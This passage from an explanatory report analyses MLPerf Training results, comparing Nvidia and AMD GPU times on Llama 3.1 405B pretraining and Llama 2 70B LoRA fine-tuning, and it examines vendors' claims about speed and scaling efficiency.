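The 10-minute result also came from a larger system. Nvidia puts the scaling efficiency from 512 to 5,120 GPUs at 85%. In the same round, Nvidia reported a further gain from Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300 NVL72 rack, which ran the 405B test at more than four times Hopper's speed. In June 2026 CoreWeave trained the model in 9.77 minutes on 4,096 of these GPUs, according to its statement published by MLCommons. The 5,120 ordinary Blackwell GPUs had taken slightly longer seven months earlier.

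Azure set the best time, 7.07 minutes, with 8,192 GPUs, again using 64 in each of its 128 GB200 racks. The probable Hopper record of June 2025 came from the same number of GPUs, so a year of new hardware and software made a system of that size 2.9 times as fast.

azinheidarshenas reports a "weak scaling" efficiency of 99.8% for Azure's system, which is not comparable with CoreWeave's 91%. Weak scaling keeps the work of each GPU constant, so a larger system processes a larger batch in each step. Azure found that a step took the same time on 8,192 GPUs as on 7,168. This shows that its network copes well with more racks, but larger batches can require more training data, so the time to train may not fall in proportion. Compared with Nvidia's 10-minute entry, Azure used 60% more GPUs and finished 1.41 times as fast, an efficiency of 88% across two different systems.

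Azure's time is likely to remain the record because Llama 3.1 405B is no longer among the seven tests that Nvidia (2026) lists for version 6.1, published on 16 November 2026. That round included the first results from Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. On the DeepSeek-V3 test, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes, while the same number of Blackwell Ultra GPUs took 8.03. The largest systems had 10,240 GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). Nvidia and Azure each entered one of that size, which is smaller than Nvidia's H100 system of June 2024.

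## What did AMD's first entries show?

In June 2025 AMD's newest GPU, the MI325X, fine-tuned a language model about as fast as Nvidia's H200 and took twice as long as Blackwell. AMD also entered the older MI300X, and ran both chips on a single test in servers with eight GPUs.

The test adapts Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to summarize US government reports. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively few computing resources.

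### How LoRA works

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. For each one, the system typically stores about 16 bytes: the weight, its latest correction and several running values. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, but eight H100s have only 640.

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Where a layer would multiply its input by a large matrix *W*, it now multiplies by *W* + *BA*. *B* is tall and narrow, and *A* is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as *W* but they contain far fewer numbers. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, and a narrow side ("rank") of 16:

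Frozen weights in *W*: 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 67 million

Trained weights in *B* and *A*: 2 × 8,192 × 16 ≈ 262,000

Only the trained weights, 0.4% of the total in this example, need gradients and optimizer states. The frozen weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which leaves plenty of memory on one eight-GPU server for the rest of the work.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. Every example still has to pass through all 70 billion weights, and the error has to travel back through them. The system skips only the corrections to the frozen weights, which cuts the work from about six operations per weight for each token to four. An average run on this test uses some 3,150 samples of up to 8,192 tokens:

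4 × 70 × 10⁹ × 3,150 × 8,192 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about a thousandth of the computation in the 405B test.

According to MLCommons' *Introduction to MLPerf Training*, the task force that designed the test considered retraining the whole model and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but chose LoRA because it took less compute and was already popular. The GovReport dataset pairs reports from bodies such as the Congressional Research Service with summaries. The task force chose samples of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,100 words, because that was the longest context that fitted on eight accelerators.

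The target loss of 0.925, which equals a perplexity of about 2.5, is calculated only on the tokens of the summary. ROUGE, the usual measure of summaries, compares their wording with a reference summary but takes a long time to compute. The task force found a correlation of 0.9 between ROUGE and the loss, so this target has a clearer link to useful work than the 405B test's target.

### The eight-GPU times

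Six other companies submitted results on AMD's two chips. AMD (2025) published their times, and Nvidia published the times for its own GPUs.

| GPU | Memory per GPU (gigabytes) | Submitter | Time to train (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 192 | Dell | 28.99 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 | MangoBoost | 29.6 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 | Oracle | 30.42 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 | Supermicro | 21.75 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 | GigaComputing | 22.1 |
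| AMD MI325X | 256 | Quanta Cloud Technology | 22.43 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | Nvidia, previous round | 27.93 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | Nvidia, previous round | about 24.0 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | about 180 | Nvidia | 11.14 |

The H200 figure comes from a later Nvidia run of 21.84 minutes, which the company describes as 10% faster than its official score.

AMD's announcement gives the company's own scores only as ratios. It puts the MI325X up to 8% ahead of the H200 and up to 30% ahead of the MI300X, which implies:

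MI325X: 24.0 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 22.2 minutes

MI300X: 22.2 × 1.30 ≈ 28.9 minutes

Both estimates fit the partners' results, and xpu.pub found that the partners roughly matched AMD. The three MI325X times are within about 3% of each other and the three MI300X times within 5%, so the speeds do not depend on one unusually good machine. The partners' results are not fully independent, though, because AMD helped with their entries.

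### How much did memory and software matter?

More memory speeds up training in two ways. The system needs intermediate results from the prediction stage to calculate corrections, and if it has no room to keep them, it has to compute them again. A GPU that can hold the whole model also avoids the communication needed when a model is split across GPUs. Nvidia fitted all of Llama 2 70B on each Blackwell GPU, partly by storing some intermediate results as 8-bit numbers, so each GPU could work on its own examples.

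The H100 and H200 have the same processor design and differ mainly in memory, so comparing their results shows how much of a difference memory can make. The H200, which has more and faster memory, finished the test 16% faster.

Genkina says the main difference between AMD's two chips is also extra memory, but that probably does not explain the whole 30% gain. AMD rates the MI325X at 1,000 watts and the MI300X at 750, so the newer chip can also run its processor harder. Krai later reported in its statement to MLCommons that Nvidia GH200 chips drawing about 510 watts took 30–35% longer on the same test than H200s drawing about 700. It largely attributes the gap to power.

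Memory size clearly cannot explain Blackwell's lead. The MI325X has more memory than Blackwell and still took twice as long.

Software accounts for part of every result. AMD credits version 6.5 of ROCm, its GPU software, with a faster attention routine and support for Transformer Engine, a library for low-precision training. The 10% gain on Nvidia's H200 came from software alone, and a gain of that size is enough to change the order of two similar chips.

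### Did the MI325X beat the H200?

AMD's claim of a lead of up to 8% is correct against the latest reviewed H200 score. But that score came from the previous round, so AMD was comparing its newest software with Nvidia's software from six months earlier.

Nvidia's later H200 time of 21.84 minutes, published alongside the June results, removes AMD's lead. It is slightly faster than AMD's implied 22.2 minutes and almost identical to Supermicro's 21.75. The Nvidia figure is unverified because it did not go through MLPerf's review, so it deserves less weight than an official score. Even without it, the lead was small for a test on which each score has an error of about 5%. The safest conclusion is that the two chips are about equal, and Genkina also describes them as on par.

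AMD's charts made the difference look larger. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Training v5.0 is Out* points out that their vertical axes do not appear to start at zero.

The comparison between the MI300X and the H100 has the same problem with dates, since the H100 score is also from the previous round. In that comparison, AMD was about 3% behind on its own implied time.

### MangoBoost's larger systems

MangoBoost, which sells networking hardware and AI software, was the first company to enter several linked servers with AMD's data-center GPUs.

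| MI300X GPUs | Time to train (minutes) | Speedup | Scaling efficiency from 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.6 | – | – |
| 16 | 16.32 | 1.81 | 91% |
| 32 | 10.92 | 2.71 | 68% |

MangoBoost's press release on Business Wire claims "near-linear scaling efficiency (95–100%)". Quantum Zeitgeist's *AMD GPUs Speed LLM Training with MangoBoost* gives 95.1%. Neither explains what the percentage measures. It cannot be based on time to train, because no pair of the three times gives 95%. Even from 16 to 32 GPUs, the efficiency is only 75%.

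The figure may refer to samples processed per second. At 95.1% efficiency, 32 GPUs would process samples 3.80 times as fast as eight. Since they finished only 2.71 times as fast, they would have needed about 40% more samples to reach the target. This is plausible because larger systems usually train with larger batches, but it is only a guess at what MangoBoost meant.

xpu.pub calls the scaling mediocre. Some of the weakness lies in the test, which is too small to keep many GPUs busy. Nvidia's best time was 0.56 minutes, almost certainly on its 512-GPU system. That is about 20 times as fast as eight Blackwell GPUs with 64 times as many chips, an efficiency of 31%. A fair verdict on MangoBoost would need an Nvidia result with 32 GPUs. In absolute terms, its four servers were about as fast as eight Blackwell GPUs.

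### Was AMD one generation behind?

Genkina concludes from the fine-tuning results that AMD was one generation behind Nvidia. This is a good summary for a single server, because the MI325X matched the best Hopper chip just as Blackwell arrived.

The results don't show whether the same is true of large training systems. AMD had no entry on the 405B test, where the GPUs must split one model and exchange data constantly, and it had no rack like the GB200 NVL72 to enter. Its disadvantage there could have been larger than one generation. AMD probably had enough memory for the test. At 16 bytes per weight, training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.5 terabytes plus room for intermediate results, and 64 MI325X GPUs have 16 terabytes. AMD would also have needed software that split the model efficiently across servers, and enough GPUs to finish in a reasonable time.

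AMD defends its choice by arguing that most companies adapt an existing model instead of building a large one from scratch. Techniques such as LoRA make adaptation affordable. The test's popularity supports AMD's argument. It drew 30 submissions in its first round, in 2024, and Genkina calls it the most popular test in MLPerf Training.

A company that plans to fine-tune models on one server can therefore learn a lot from AMD's results. But pretraining matters more to the chip market than the number of companies doing it suggests. xpu.pub notes that the few companies that train the largest models spend billions of dollars a year on accelerators. Those companies had no AMD pretraining results to help them decide what to buy.

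### Catching up on a single server

AMD's next chip, the MI355X, finished the fine-tuning test in 10.18 minutes in November 2025. AMD reports that it was 2.8 times as fast as the MI300X and 2.1 times as fast as the MI325X with the same training code, so most of the improvement came from the hardware. By those ratios, the MI300X would take about 28.5 minutes and the MI325X about 21.4, only slightly less than in June.

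AMD again compared its new chip with an old Nvidia score, Blackwell's 11.14 minutes from June, and claimed a lead of nearly 10%. The differences were 3% and 6% against newer results from B200 and B300 servers that also used 8-bit numbers. These comparisons leave out Nvidia's own entries, which had moved to faster 4-bit numbers. AMD argued that 4-bit training was not ready for production because it reduced accuracy and often required a switch back to 8-bit partway through.

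Seven months later AMD entered a 4-bit method that makes the same switch. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, explain that Llama 2 70B did not reach the target with 4-bit numbers alone. Their method works in four steps:

1. Before training starts, the system converts the frozen weights to 4-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit copy in the server's main memory.
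2. It trains with 4-bit numbers for most of the run. Each group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, and a mathematical rotation spreads out extreme values that would otherwise cause large rounding errors.
3. It deletes the 4-bit weights and loads the 8-bit copy onto the GPUs.
4. It trains with 8-bit numbers until the model reaches the target.

With this method and other software improvements, the MI355X was 19% faster than in November and 3.5 times as fast as AMD's first MI300X entry. Its time must have been about 8.4 minutes, which AMD (2026) says is within 5% of the B200's. Ten partners entered AMD systems in that round, and their results on the two language-model tests were within 6% of AMD's.

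But the B200 was no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. In the statements collected by MLCommons, ASUSTeK reports 6.584 minutes for a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. It labels the test "Llama 2 7B inference", but the only Llama 2 test in the round was the 70B fine-tuning one. AMD's time was close to the B200's, so a time this fast probably came from Blackwell Ultra. If so, AMD's chip took about 28% longer than Nvidia's fastest, a much smaller gap than the factor of two in June 2025.

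Nvidia has since moved ahead again. It reports that in version 6.1 (November 2026), Vera Rubin was 1.5 times as fast per GPU as Blackwell Ultra on the fine-tuning test. It also says 80% of closed-division entries ran on its platforms. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* has technical accounts of its entries in versions 5.1 and 6.0 but none for 6.1, so AMD may have skipped that round.

### Has anyone run the 405B test on AMD chips?

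In November 2025 AMD added the smaller Llama 3.1 8B pretraining test, using one server as it had in its first entries. Its first entries with several servers came in June 2026, on the image-generation model FLUX.1. AMD used 64 MI325X GPUs, and Oracle worked with AMD on a system of 512 MI300X GPUs.

AMD presents the 512-GPU run as equal in scale to Nvidia's largest submission, but Arunachalam and colleagues make clear that this is true only of the FLUX.1 test. Cloud companies entered up to 8,192 Nvidia GPUs on other tests in the same round.

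The FLUX.1 runs show that AMD systems can train across many servers, but they are weak evidence of how those systems would perform on the 405B test. AMD's 64-GPU entry used data parallelism, so it does not show how well the GPUs would train one huge model split across them.

After the June 2026 round, the investor site What The Chip Happened was still waiting for an AMD result on DeepSeek-V3 or a 405B-class model with at least 1,000 GPUs. The 405B test was not in the next round, so a direct comparison under MLPerf rules is now unlikely. AMD plans to compete with Nvidia's racks using Helios, a rack-scale system built around its next-generation MI400 series chips.
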